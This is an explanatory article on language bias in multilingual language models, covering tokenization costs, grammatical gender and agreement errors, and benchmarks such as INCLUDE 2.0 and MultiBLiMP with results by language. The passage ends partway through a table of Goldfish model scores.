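# Language bias in multilingual language models: weaker output outside English and errors of grammatical agreement

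## Languages, agreement and how multilingual models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Most are multilingual, meaning that developers train a single model on text in many languages and people use it in all of them. A multilingual model usually answers less accurately and writes less correctly outside English, a pattern called language bias. Some of its failures are errors of fact or reasoning, and others are errors of grammar, especially in languages whose words must change form to match one another. English has few such rules, so a test written for English or translated from it seldom catches these grammatical mistakes.

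### Pretraining, post-training and the supply of text

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through an enormous collection of text and predicts the next piece at every point. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more probable next time. Developers don't give the model rules of grammar. It learns to write "she walks" rather than "she walk" because "walks" followed "she" more often than "walk" did in the text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, using examples of good answers and often people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

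The pieces are called tokens, and the program that cuts text into them is a tokenizer. A common way to build one starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent English words therefore end up as one token each, while words from a language that is rare in the collection stay in fragments. In *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) compared the number of tokens per character across languages. Close European languages took about 1.1 times as many as English. Khmer took 2.2 times as many with Google's tokenizer, and Khmer and Tigrinya took 10 to 13 times as many with those of Mistral and NVIDIA. Providers charge by the token and cap the length of a conversation in tokens, so speakers of these languages pay more and reach the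 limit sooner. Counting per character overstates the burden for a script like Chinese, because one Chinese character carries more meaning than one Latin letter.

A model can only learn forms that it meets, and the supply of text is extremely unequal. Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what goes into most commercial models. Researchers therefore use a stand-in, the Common Crawl share: the percentage of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, that are in a given language. These are some of the shares that Burkert and colleagues list for a 2026 crawl, with their figures for speakers:

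| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| French | 310 | 4.61% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% |

The number of speakers explains only part of this imbalance. English has roughly 4,000 times as many speakers as Fijian but roughly 400,000 times as many pages. Arabic has nearly three times as many speakers as German but about a ninth of the pages. The ten languages in the test with the fewest pages, including Tagalog and Fijian, together have about as many speakers as German but make up less than 0.04% of the archive.

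Languages with much digital text are called high-resource and those with little are called low-resource, but the line between them is a matter of judgement. Burkert and colleagues sort their 30 languages into three tiers of ten, based only partly on the shares. They put Arabic and Korean in the top tier, although Czech and Indonesian have more pages, because every major laboratory gives Arabic and Korean dedicated post-training and evaluation. The shares are also rough. Language-identification software probably misses many pages in non-Latin scripts, so the true figures for Khmer or Tigrinya are probably somewhat higher. Some laboratories also leave out a language's data entirely, while others seek more. Even if the shares were off by a factor of two or three, Fijian would still have almost no text.

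### How words change form

Morphology is the way words are built and change form, and also the study of this. Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks number, person, gender, case or tense, as when "walk" becomes "walked". Agreement requires a word's form to match a feature of another word. For example, "the boys walk" becomes "the boy walks" because the verb has to match its subject in number.

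Many languages also have grammatical gender, a sorting of nouns into classes that other words must agree with. The word for "table" is feminine in French (*la table*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*), so a model cannot carry the gender over from one language to the other and has to learn it noun by noun. Nouns for people usually match the person's gender, but the German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is neuter. *MT-GenEval* (2022), a test of gender in machine translation, describes English as showing gender only on some pronouns and nouns. French, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and other languages in that test may also show it on verbs and adjectives.

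Linguists sort languages into broad types by how much they pack into a word:

- Isolating languages hardly inflect at all. Vietnamese *tôi ăn* means "I eat" and *tôi đã ăn* "I ate"; a separate word marks the past and the verb stays as it is.
- Fusional languages press several meanings into one ending. In Spanish *comí*, "I ate", the single letter *-í* marks the past tense, the first person and the singular all at once.
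- Agglutinative languages string together endings that mostly carry one meaning each. Turkish *evlerinizden*, "from your houses", is *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-iniz* (your) and *-den* (from).

These are tendencies, and real languages mix them. The differences matter for training because a language with more inflection spreads the same amount of text over more word forms. A Turkish noun has dozens of forms, while an English noun has about two, and some of the Turkish forms may be missing from the training data of a model with little Turkish text. A tokenizer can make this worse by splitting words at points that don't match the boundaries between their endings.

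### One sentence, two speakers

The example sentence is "I was tired and I went home", said first by a man and then by a woman, with each word that changes with the speaker in bold.

| Language | Said by a man | Said by a woman | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I was tired and I went home. | I was tired and I went home. | none of 7 |
| French | J'étais **fatigué** et je suis **rentré** à la maison. | J'étais **fatiguée** et je suis **rentrée** à la maison. | 2 of 10 |
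| Hindi | Maĩ **thakā** **huā** **thā** aur maĩ ghar **gayā**. | Maĩ **thakī** **huī** **thī** aur maĩ ghar **gayī**. | 4 of 8 |

In French, the adjective for "tired" and the participle in "went home" each add an *-e* in the feminine. The two forms sound the same, so a mistake shows only in writing. In Hindi, all four words in *thakā huā* ("tired"), *thā* ("was") and *gayā* ("went") change *-ā* to *-ī*, but the pronoun *maĩ* ("I") doesn't mark gender. *Multilingual Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes the same pattern in Hindi, Punjabi, Marathi and Urdu, where the word for "I" is neutral and the verb must show the gender. Gender marking in Hindi also depends on tense. The simple past combines the verb's root with an ending for number and gender, according to *Perfect Form of the Verb = Simple Past Form of the Verb*, a lesson from a UNC Hindi course. The verb "to be" has gendered forms in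 the simple past but not in the simple present, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Making Hindi Grammar Inclusive*, so "I am tired" has one fewer gendered word than "I was tired".

In this example, a gender error is therefore impossible in English but possible in two places in French and four in Hindi. Suppose a model picked each form correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. It would get about 4% of the French sentences wrong and nearly 8% of the Hindi ones, even though its accuracy per word was the same. Real models' choices are not independent, because they write from left to right, and after *thakī* the feminine forms become far more likely. That reduces the number of sentences that mix genders, but it makes the first choice decisive. If a woman is speaking and the model starts with *thakā*, the rest may agree in the masculine, producing a grammatical sentence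 whose error a reader could not detect from the sentence alone.

A model also makes mistakes if it puts everything into the speaker's gender, because it will add feminine endings where they don't belong. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues point out in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* that French participles agree with the subject after the auxiliary *être* ("to be") but not after *avoir* ("to have"): *elles sont montées*, but *elles ont monté*. In Hindi, men and women both say *maĩne kām kiyā* for "I did the work", because in this construction the verb agrees with *kām* ("work"), a masculine noun.

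Non-binary speakers have no settled form to use. The University of Texas page proposes non-binary past forms of "to be" because the masculine plural, which people in parts of India use for everyone, can still sound male. Voice assistants also need a gendered form in Hindi. "I am looking" is either *dekh rahā hū̃* (masculine) or *dekh rahī hū̃* (feminine), while the English sentence doesn't mark the speaker's gender.

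### Three ways for output to be worse

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in French about the capital of Australia. The reply "Sydney est la capitale de l'Australie" is in flawless French but gives a wrong answer. "La capitale est situé à l'intérieur des terres" (the capital lies inland) is true but contains a wrong form, since *capitale* is feminine and requires *située*. A third reply might be true and grammatical but have unnatural wording that strikes a French reader as something nobody would write.

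A model can fail in any one of these ways and not in the others, so each needs its own measurement. Jumelet and colleagues draw a related distinction between formal competence, the command of a language's rules, and functional competence, the ability to do things with the language. They observe that most multilingual tests measure the second. The clearest example is a multiple-choice exam, where the model replies with only a letter and would get the same score even if every sentence it wrote were ungrammatical. *MENLO* (2025), a framework for judging native-like quality in 47 languages, splits quality into four parts: the language itself, its fit to the local variety and culture, factual correctness, and style and helpfulness.

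Researchers can catch wrong answers with an answer key. To test for wrong forms, they often use a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one form and only one of which is grammatical, and check which the model gives a higher probability. Unnatural wording is harder to detect because a text can sound unnatural without an error in any one sentence. One approach is to look for translationese, the traces that translation leaves in a text. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each of five languages on human writing only, half of it original and half translated. The German classifier, trained on European Parliament speeches, distinguished the two with 99.8% accuracy. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3, both now old models, the first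 sentence of a speech and had them continue it in German. The classifier marked 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated.

The strongest single clue was the word *auch* ("also"), which is more common in original German than in translated German. The models' use of it leaned towards the translated pattern. A native speaker who judged single German sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated and 37.5% of Llama's. This does not refute the classifier, which saw passages of about 2,000 tokens, because a reader would not notice one missing *auch* in a single sentence. The human check was also limited. It covered only 60 sentences per language, spread across every kind of text compared, and the paper's own authors were the judges.

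The classifier may partly be detecting machine style in general, since it also flagged some of the models' English. On a smaller collection limited to speeches by confirmed native speakers, it flagged almost none of the English, and the German rate was still 18 to 26 points higher. Greek and Pashto texts looked less translated than German and Spanish ones, even though both languages have less text to train on. The Pashto result is uncertain because that classifier was right only 87.5% of the time and some of its "original" Pashto, taken from Wikipedia, may itself be translated. If the Greek result holds, naturalness does not depend only on the amount of training text. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the web may contain more translated German and Spanish for a model to imitate, or that the model works partly in English internally. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

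Nine studies and experiments examine these failures, and most look at one kind at a time. INCLUDE 2.0 consists of exam questions in English and in the local language. Jumelet and colleagues test subject-verb agreement in 101 languages, MORPHOGEN requires a model to rewrite a sentence for a speaker of the other gender, and Burkert and colleagues test whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Three others look for causes. Arnett and Bergen investigate whether complex word structure makes a language harder for a model to learn, Wendler and colleagues look inside Meta's Llama 2 for signs that it works through English, and another set of experiments tracks how a model's grammar changes when post-training makes it an assistant. The remaining two examine the kinds of system people deal with, namely voice agents that handle customer service in five languages and chatbots that answer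 questions about elections in Spanish.

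## Exam questions in English and in the local language: INCLUDE 2.0

To test whether a model answers less accurately outside English, researchers usually give it the same exam in two languages. The English gap is its score in English minus its score in the other language. For years, the second version was a translation of an English exam, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Machine translation made this cheap. Global-MMLU, which mixes human and machine translation, now covers 42 languages.

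### What translation does to an exam

Translated MMLU keeps its American content. A model may answer its questions on American law correctly in Swahili but be unable to answer questions about Kenyan law, which the translated exam does not test.

Translation also adds errors. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) had native speakers check exam questions that Claude Sonnet 4 had translated into English from 13 languages. They marked a translation as poor if it lost important meaning or was misleading. They marked none of the translations from Telugu as poor, compared with 5% of those from Persian and 7% of those from Nepali. Errors are probably more common in translations from English into languages with little text on the web.

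Such rates matter because the gaps between languages are often only a few points. If a model answers 90% of sound questions correctly and has to guess on the 5% that translation has ruined, it gets a quarter of those right when there are four options. Its score then falls by about three points (5% of the difference between 90 and 25). In a translated MMLU, this loss lowers only the non-English scores, so it looks as if the model is weaker in those languages.

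### How INCLUDE 2.0 works

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, worked in the opposite direction. They collected exams that people sit in their own languages, including school and university exams, professional certificates and driving tests. The collection has over 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, and about 78% of it was previously unpublished. Native speakers corrected errors in the extracted text and removed questions that depended on a picture or table. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then translated every question into English, so each exists in two versions. It also sorted the questions into four kinds:

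- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics or anatomy.
- Region-conditional questions have different answers in different places, such as the speed limit or the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions concern one place but are well documented worldwide, such as capitals and major wars.
- Region-embedded questions concern one place and draw on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or traditional instruments.

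All questions except the region-agnostic ones count as region-specific. The labels are approximate. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 agreed with each person about 80% of the time on average.

If a model gets a question wrong in Hausa, it may lack the fact or it may have misread the Hausa. Asking the same question in English helps to show which. If the English answer is right, the model has the fact but failed to use it in Hausa. If both answers are wrong, it probably lacks the fact. Region-agnostic questions serve as a control because they require no local knowledge, so a gap between the two languages on these questions should come from the language alone.

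Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, but 34% of those from Ghana and 30% of those from Nigeria. The models may not have learned the facts needed to answer them. On about half of the Ghanaian ones, however, the models did significantly worse than chance, which happens when many of them choose the same wrong option. In those cases, they may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

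### Results for 24 models

The researchers tested four commercial models and 20 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. One open-weight model counts twice because it was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of right answers for eight of these models, averaged so that every language counts equally. Guessing would score 25%. A negative gap means the model did better in the original language.

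| Model | Original language | English | English gap | English gap, region-agnostic questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | −8.5 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | −6.2 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | −4.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1 | 66.8 | −3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | −2.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 54.5 | 59.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
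| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 12.3 | 16.3 |

All four commercial models did better in the original language, and every open-weight model except Gemma 4 did better in English. Local knowledge explains part of the commercial models' result. On region-embedded questions, Gemini scored 75.2% in the original language and 63.3% in English, perhaps because it learned those facts from local text.

Local knowledge cannot explain why Gemini was also 5.6 points better in the original language on region-agnostic questions. A physics problem should not be harder for Gemini in English, so the likelier cause is the quality of the English text. About one question in eight is on language and linguistics, and some of these can hardly be translated. For example, a Spanish exam question that asks which of four words needs a written accent has no right answer once the words are in English. People did not check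 all of GPT-5.5's translations, and Romanou and colleagues list translation quality among the possible causes. Some models may also have been trained on the exams in their original wording.

### How often a change of language costs the right answer

Average scores can hide losses in one direction behind gains in the other. To count the losses, the researchers took the region-specific questions that a model got right in English and computed the share that it got wrong in the original language. The calculation looks like this for an invented model and 100 questions of each kind:

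| Result | Region-specific questions | Region-agnostic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 48 | 63 |
| Right only in English | 12 | 12 |
| Right only in the original | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong in both | 30 | 20 |
| Total right in English | 48 + 12 = 60 | 63 + 12 = 75 |
| Share of these wrong in the original | 12 / 60 = 20% | 12 / 75 = 16% |

The share is out of the 60 questions that the model got right in English, not all 100. On the region-specific questions, the model scores only two points higher in English (60 against 58), because the ten questions it gets right only in the original language almost offset the twelve it gets right only in English. Subtracting the region-agnostic share leaves four points that general trouble with the language does not explain.

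For the real models, the share ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 57.5% for Llama 3.1-8B. These losses made up 3.8% and 24.0% of all region-specific questions. Subtracting the region-agnostic share left at most 5.8 points, so Romanou and colleagues conclude that general difficulty with the language accounts for much of the loss and that local knowledge adds a little.

Guessing inflates these figures, however, because a model that guesses right in English will usually guess wrong the second time, whatever the language. Suppose a model understands both languages equally well and either knows an answer or picks at random among the four options. It then makes one lucky guess for every three wrong answers, and three quarters of those lucky guesses are followed by a wrong answer on the second attempt. The expected loss is therefore a quarter of the ratio of wrong to right answers in English.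 Llama 3.1-8B got 43.9% of the region-specific questions right in English, so it would lose about 32% of its right answers through guessing alone. Gemini, at 69.2%, would lose about 11%, more than the 9.3% it actually lost.

Real models do not guess at random, so this is a rough estimate. But it suggests that the lowest figure is not evidence of trouble with the original languages, and that guessing could account for over half of the highest. Losses in the opposite direction support this. Of the questions that Llama 3.1-8B got right in the original language, it got 44.2% wrong in English. The difference between 57.5% and 44.2% is better evidence of a language problem than either number alone. Guessing also weakens the control, because region-specific questions are harder and a larger share of the right answers to them are lucky. By the same arithmetic, guessing could produce the whole 5.8-point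 remainder for Qwen 3-32B.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Companies do not publish the sizes of their commercial models, so Romanou and colleagues studied size only in open-weight ones. They used region-agnostic questions and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It works with the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Leaving out terms for differences between model families, languages and questions, the equation is:

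log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × original + β₃ × size × original

Here "size" is the logarithm of the model's number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), measured from the average, and "original" is 1 for a question in the original language and 0 for one in English. The estimate for β₁ was 0.43, so larger models were more accurate. The estimate for β₂ was −0.37, so for a model of average size, switching from English to the original language multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.69. A model with a 60% chance in English would have about a 51% chance in the original language. A positive β₃ would mean that this gap narrows as models grow. The estimate was 0.08, but the credible interval (the range of plausible values) ran from −0.21 to 0.45, which includes zero, so the researchers found no reliable evidence that larger models have a smaller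 gap.

Size may still make a difference. At the top of that range, one step up in size on the logarithmic scale would close the gap. In the published scores on region-agnostic questions, the gap also narrowed with size in most families. It fell from 9.2 points in Gemma 3-4B to 4.0 in Gemma 3-27B, and from 16.3 in Llama 3.1-8B to 10.1 in Llama 3.1-70B. In Apertus it was 9.2 points at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The regression included models with under a billion parameters, which may score close to chance in both languages and so have little gap to narrow. Differences between families look at least as important as size. Gemma 4-31B, with less than half the parameters of Apertus-70B, had a gap of 1.2 points.

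### How local knowledge can hide the gap

In a June 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested 79 models in 13 languages and separated two opposing effects that a single score combines. A model usually handles English better than the local language, but it may find local facts more easily when the question is in the local language.

They needed to compare gaps on two sets of questions of different difficulty, so they used a scale from the statistics of school testing. Each model gets an ability θ for each language and kind of question, and each question gets a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is:

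P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The difficulty of a question stays the same in every language, so any difference in results between its two versions counts as a difference in the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues subtract the model's ability in English from its ability in the local language, so a negative number means that the model does better in English.

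On questions that need no local knowledge, models did better in English in nearly every combination of model and language, and never did better in the local language. The mean gap was −0.79 in log-odds, which divides the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that gets 80% right in English would get about 64% in the local language. The gap was smallest in French (−0.37) and Chinese (−0.44) and averaged −1.22 in Telugu and Nepali. It was larger for languages ranked lower by available data, a cruder measure than the Common Crawl share.

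On questions about local culture, the gap was much less consistent. Chinese was ahead of English by 0.48 and French by 0.42, while most other languages were near zero or slightly behind. In Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was only −0.27 on these questions, compared with −1.22 on general questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.95 to easier access to local knowledge in the local language. This difference was positive in 98% of the combinations.

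Translation could produce some of the same pattern. The general questions came from Global-MMLU and were originally in English, so any translation errors lowered the local-language score. The cultural questions were originally in the local language, so any translation errors lowered the English score. Both effects make local knowledge look more accessible in the local language than it is. The researchers reduced errors in the cultural questions by keeping only those whose translations native speakers rated as good, but they did not have the Global-MMLU translations checked in the same way. Some languages also had few cultural questions, such as Japanese with 73 and Polish with 75.

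In both studies, most open-weight models do better in English on general questions, even in INCLUDE 2.0, where the English version is the translation. The strongest commercial models seem to do better in the language the question was written in, which is English for MMLU and the local language for INCLUDE 2.0. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different versions of these models and different sets of languages, but it suggests that their remaining advantage in English is no larger than the few points that translation can add or remove.

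### Languages that beat English

English is not always a model's best language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test of reading comprehension that requires no exam knowledge. Each of its 40 questions follows a short scenario. One scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes, but finding it requires keeping track of an active and a passive clause. Linguists who were native speakers adapted the questions from English into 11 other languages. The researchers put them to GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models, and to 40 native speakers of each language.

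GPT-4o scored 82% in English, behind Spanish (94%), Catalan (92%), Italian and Chinese (89% each) and German (87%). DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% in English, behind seven languages led by Italian at 93%. Grok-3 scored 91% in English, level with its other best languages. All three models did worst in Greek and Japanese. In Japanese they scored between 51% and 59%, little better than chance. People scored between 94% and 98% in every language.

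Catalan has far less text online than English, so the amount of training text alone cannot explain these results. Accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is close to Spanish. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may handle some languages more efficiently, but they did not test this.

The result is good evidence that models do not perform best in English at every skill. It is weaker evidence about the English gap on exams, because the test covers one narrow type of sentence and a model's trouble with it may not carry over to other questions. It also does not show that models perform more evenly across languages than exams suggest, since GPT-4o's scores in Spanish and Japanese differed by 35 points.

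### Scores that companies publish

Some companies publish scores by language for their own models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU for its current Claude models, with each model's score in English set to 100%:

| Model | Spanish | German | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
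| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gap has almost closed for the strongest model, but the smallest one still does much worse in Yoruba than in English. Progress has been fast. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* put Claude Opus 4 at 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Haiku 3.5 at 46.1%. Those figures came from a different version of MMLU, translated by professionals, so the comparison is rough. New models do not always improve on old ones. In 2025, OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on MMLU in 13 languages, and according to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, GPT-5-main did slightly worse in all 13 than the earlier o3-high.

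A gap given as a percentage of the English score looks smaller than it may feel to a user. If a model scores 95% in English and 98.5% of that in Yoruba, its Yoruba score is about 93.6%. Its error rate rises from 5% to 6.4%, which is over a quarter more wrong answers. Anthropic leaves out questions that the model did not answer or that a safety filter blocked. These were at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, but Fable 5.2's largest gap is only 1.5%.

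Of the 14 languages other than English that the company lists, Yoruba is the weakest for every model. Many languages in INCLUDE 2.0 have less text online than Yoruba. In Ewe, spoken in Ghana, the best model that Romanou and colleagues tested got 45% right, while in Turkish the best got 95%. Exams differ in difficulty from country to country, so this 50-point difference doesn't measure the language gap. Bad questions can also lower a score. The best model got only 32% in Galician, which is hard to explain by weak command of the language, because Galician is closely related to Portuguese and has far more text online than Ewe.

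## Subject-verb agreement in 101 languages: MultiBLiMP

Exam questions like those in INCLUDE 2.0 reveal little about a model's grammar, so researchers test grammar with minimal pairs, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time.

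### Comparing two probabilities

At each point in a sentence, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add up the logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

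The vertical bar means "given". Here is the calculation for the two sentences about the keys, with invented numbers and natural logarithms:

| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −24.00 | −24.00 |
| are / is | log 0.12 = −2.12 | log 0.05 = −3.00 |
| on | log 0.05 = −3.00 | log 0.06 = −2.81 |
| the | log 0.60 = −0.51 | log 0.60 = −0.51 |
| table | log 0.10 = −2.30 | log 0.10 = −2.30 |
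| Sum | −31.93 | −32.62 |

The sum for "are" is higher (less negative), so the model gets this pair right. The first five words add the same amount to both sums, so they don't affect the difference. The sums differ by 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2, so the model gives the grammatical sentence about twice the probability of the other. Both probabilities are very low, but the test only compares them.

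Jumelet and colleagues report each model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs it gets right, and its margin, which is the average difference between the two sums. They score whole sentences because the verb sometimes comes before its subject. In "Where is the keys?", the mistake only appears at the word "keys", so a comparison at the verb alone would miss it.

### From English to a handful of languages

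The method goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The researchers took English sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities an LSTM gave to the singular and plural forms of a verb. It favoured the wrong form 6.78% of the time. A network they trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural was wrong only 0.83% of the time.

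Most of these sentences were easy because the subject was close to the verb. The hard ones had an attractor, a noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in the example above. With a single attractor, even a much larger LSTM from Google was wrong 28.5% of the time. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement.

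Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more favourable conclusion with better-tuned LSTMs, and added Italian, Hebrew and Russian. To keep the networks from relying on meaning, they also replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The Italian network chose the right form in 85.5% of the nonsense sentences, compared with 88.4% for native speakers.

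On real sentences, English had the lowest accuracy, at 81%, against 92% for Italian and 96% for Russian. The researchers suggest that English words change form too rarely to give a network many clues about structure. The evidence for this is weak, because the English set had only 41 sentences and some of the "wrong" answers were defensible. In "if you have any questions or needs", for example, "needs" can be a noun.

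Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, compared languages more fairly by generating the same constructions in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian. They trained one LSTM on each language and another on all five together. Among the single-language networks, English was again the weakest, at 77%, and German the strongest, at 90%. The multilingual network did worse in every language, losing three points in English but nine in German and Russian. This was an early sign that sharing one model among languages can reduce accuracy more in some than in others.

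### Building 128,321 pairs automatically

People who know the language well wrote the grammars behind these five-language tests, and doing the same for a hundred languages would be slow and expensive. Jumelet and colleagues automated the work with two public resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks covering 168 languages. A treebank is a set of sentences with the grammar marked, including which noun is the subject of which verb. UniMorph is a database of word forms in 183 languages, which records, for example, that "walks" is the third person singular of "walk". Their program builds the pairs in four steps.

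MultiBLiMP starts by extracting sentences in which a verb has a noun or pronoun as its subject. It discards sentences that contain typing errors or foreign words, and those with subjects joined by "and", because the joined words may differ in number or gender.

The program then checks that the language really requires agreement, which Turkish often doesn't. "The boys are walking" can be *oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one, and the singular is more common. A test that treated the singular as an error would penalise a model for following normal Turkish. To avoid this, the researchers counted how often a subject and its verb match in the treebanks:

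| Subject | Word order | Verb that matches | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | subject first | plural | 0.989 | 0.161 |
| Plural | verb first | plural | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Singular | subject first | singular | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| Singular | verb first | singular | 0.992 | 0.982 |

A plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish. MultiBLiMP therefore tests Turkish only with singular subjects, where a plural verb is an error. Word order matters because it changes the verb form in some languages. In Dutch, "you do" is *jij doet*, but the verb loses its ending before *jij*, as in *doe jij*.

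The researchers used a statistical test to check whether each rate was above 0.9. They dropped the cases clearly below that threshold and kept the uncertain ones, which are common in languages with small treebanks. Ten matches out of ten, for example, would still be uncertain, because a language with a true rate of 0.9 would produce that result 35% of the time. In 14 of the 101 languages, no agreement rule clearly passed, so some of the "ungrammatical" sentences in those languages may be acceptable.

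Next, the program looks up the form of the verb that differs only in the feature under test and swaps it in, so that "the boy walks" becomes "the boy walk". One sentence can yield several pairs, since "he is" can become both "he are" and "he am".

At this point there were 1.4 million pairs, far more for some languages and constructions than for others. In the last step, the program kept at most 100 pairs for each combination of verb type, feature and word order, giving priority to unusual sentences so that short, easy ones didn't dominate. This left 128,321 pairs. They test number agreement between a subject and a finite verb (one that carries tense or person, like "walks") in 90 languages, person in 87 and gender in 34. For participles, such as the French *rentrée* ("gone home"), they test number in 35 languages, gender in 26 and person in three.

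### Results for 42 models

The test needs the model's probability for a whole sentence, which companies rarely provide for their commercial chatbots. All 42 models are therefore ones that anyone can download, and by now they are old. Jumelet and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. "Low" is the 60% of languages with the smallest shares, "high" is the 10% with the largest, and "middle" is the rest. The table shows accuracy for the largest base model in four families, with every language counting equally:

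| Model | Parameters | Low | Middle | High | English | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 82.7 |

Llama and Gemma scored almost the same in English as in other languages with much text online. Gemma did slightly better in Greek (99.5%), Bulgarian (99.2%) and French (99.1%) than in English. In the low group, Llama scored 81%, 18 points below its English score. Because guessing scores 50%, a model that identified the right form in 62% of the pairs and guessed in the rest would also score 81%.

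Larger models were more accurate. In a regression, a model's size, its family and whether it had gone through post-training explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy, and the effect of size was strongly positive (a coefficient of 4.30, almost 16 times its standard error). Going from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 raised the average from 86.9% to 90.2%, with a significant improvement in 48 languages and a significant loss in none. English was already at 99.4% in the smaller version, so the gap between English and the average narrowed. Post-training lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) examines this loss in newer models.

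### Small models that know one language

The table suggests that a model needs a lot of text to learn a language's agreement rules. The Goldfish models are evidence against this. Each is a tiny model with 125 million parameters that its developers trained on a single language, using at most a gigabyte of text. Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages. They were significantly better than the 8-billion version of Llama 3 in 39 of these and significantly worse in seven. In 14 languages they beat every other model. These are some of the accuracy figures:

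| Language | Pairs | Goldfish | Llama 3 (70 billion) | Gemma 3 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sami | 2,536 | 96.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Wolof | 705 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
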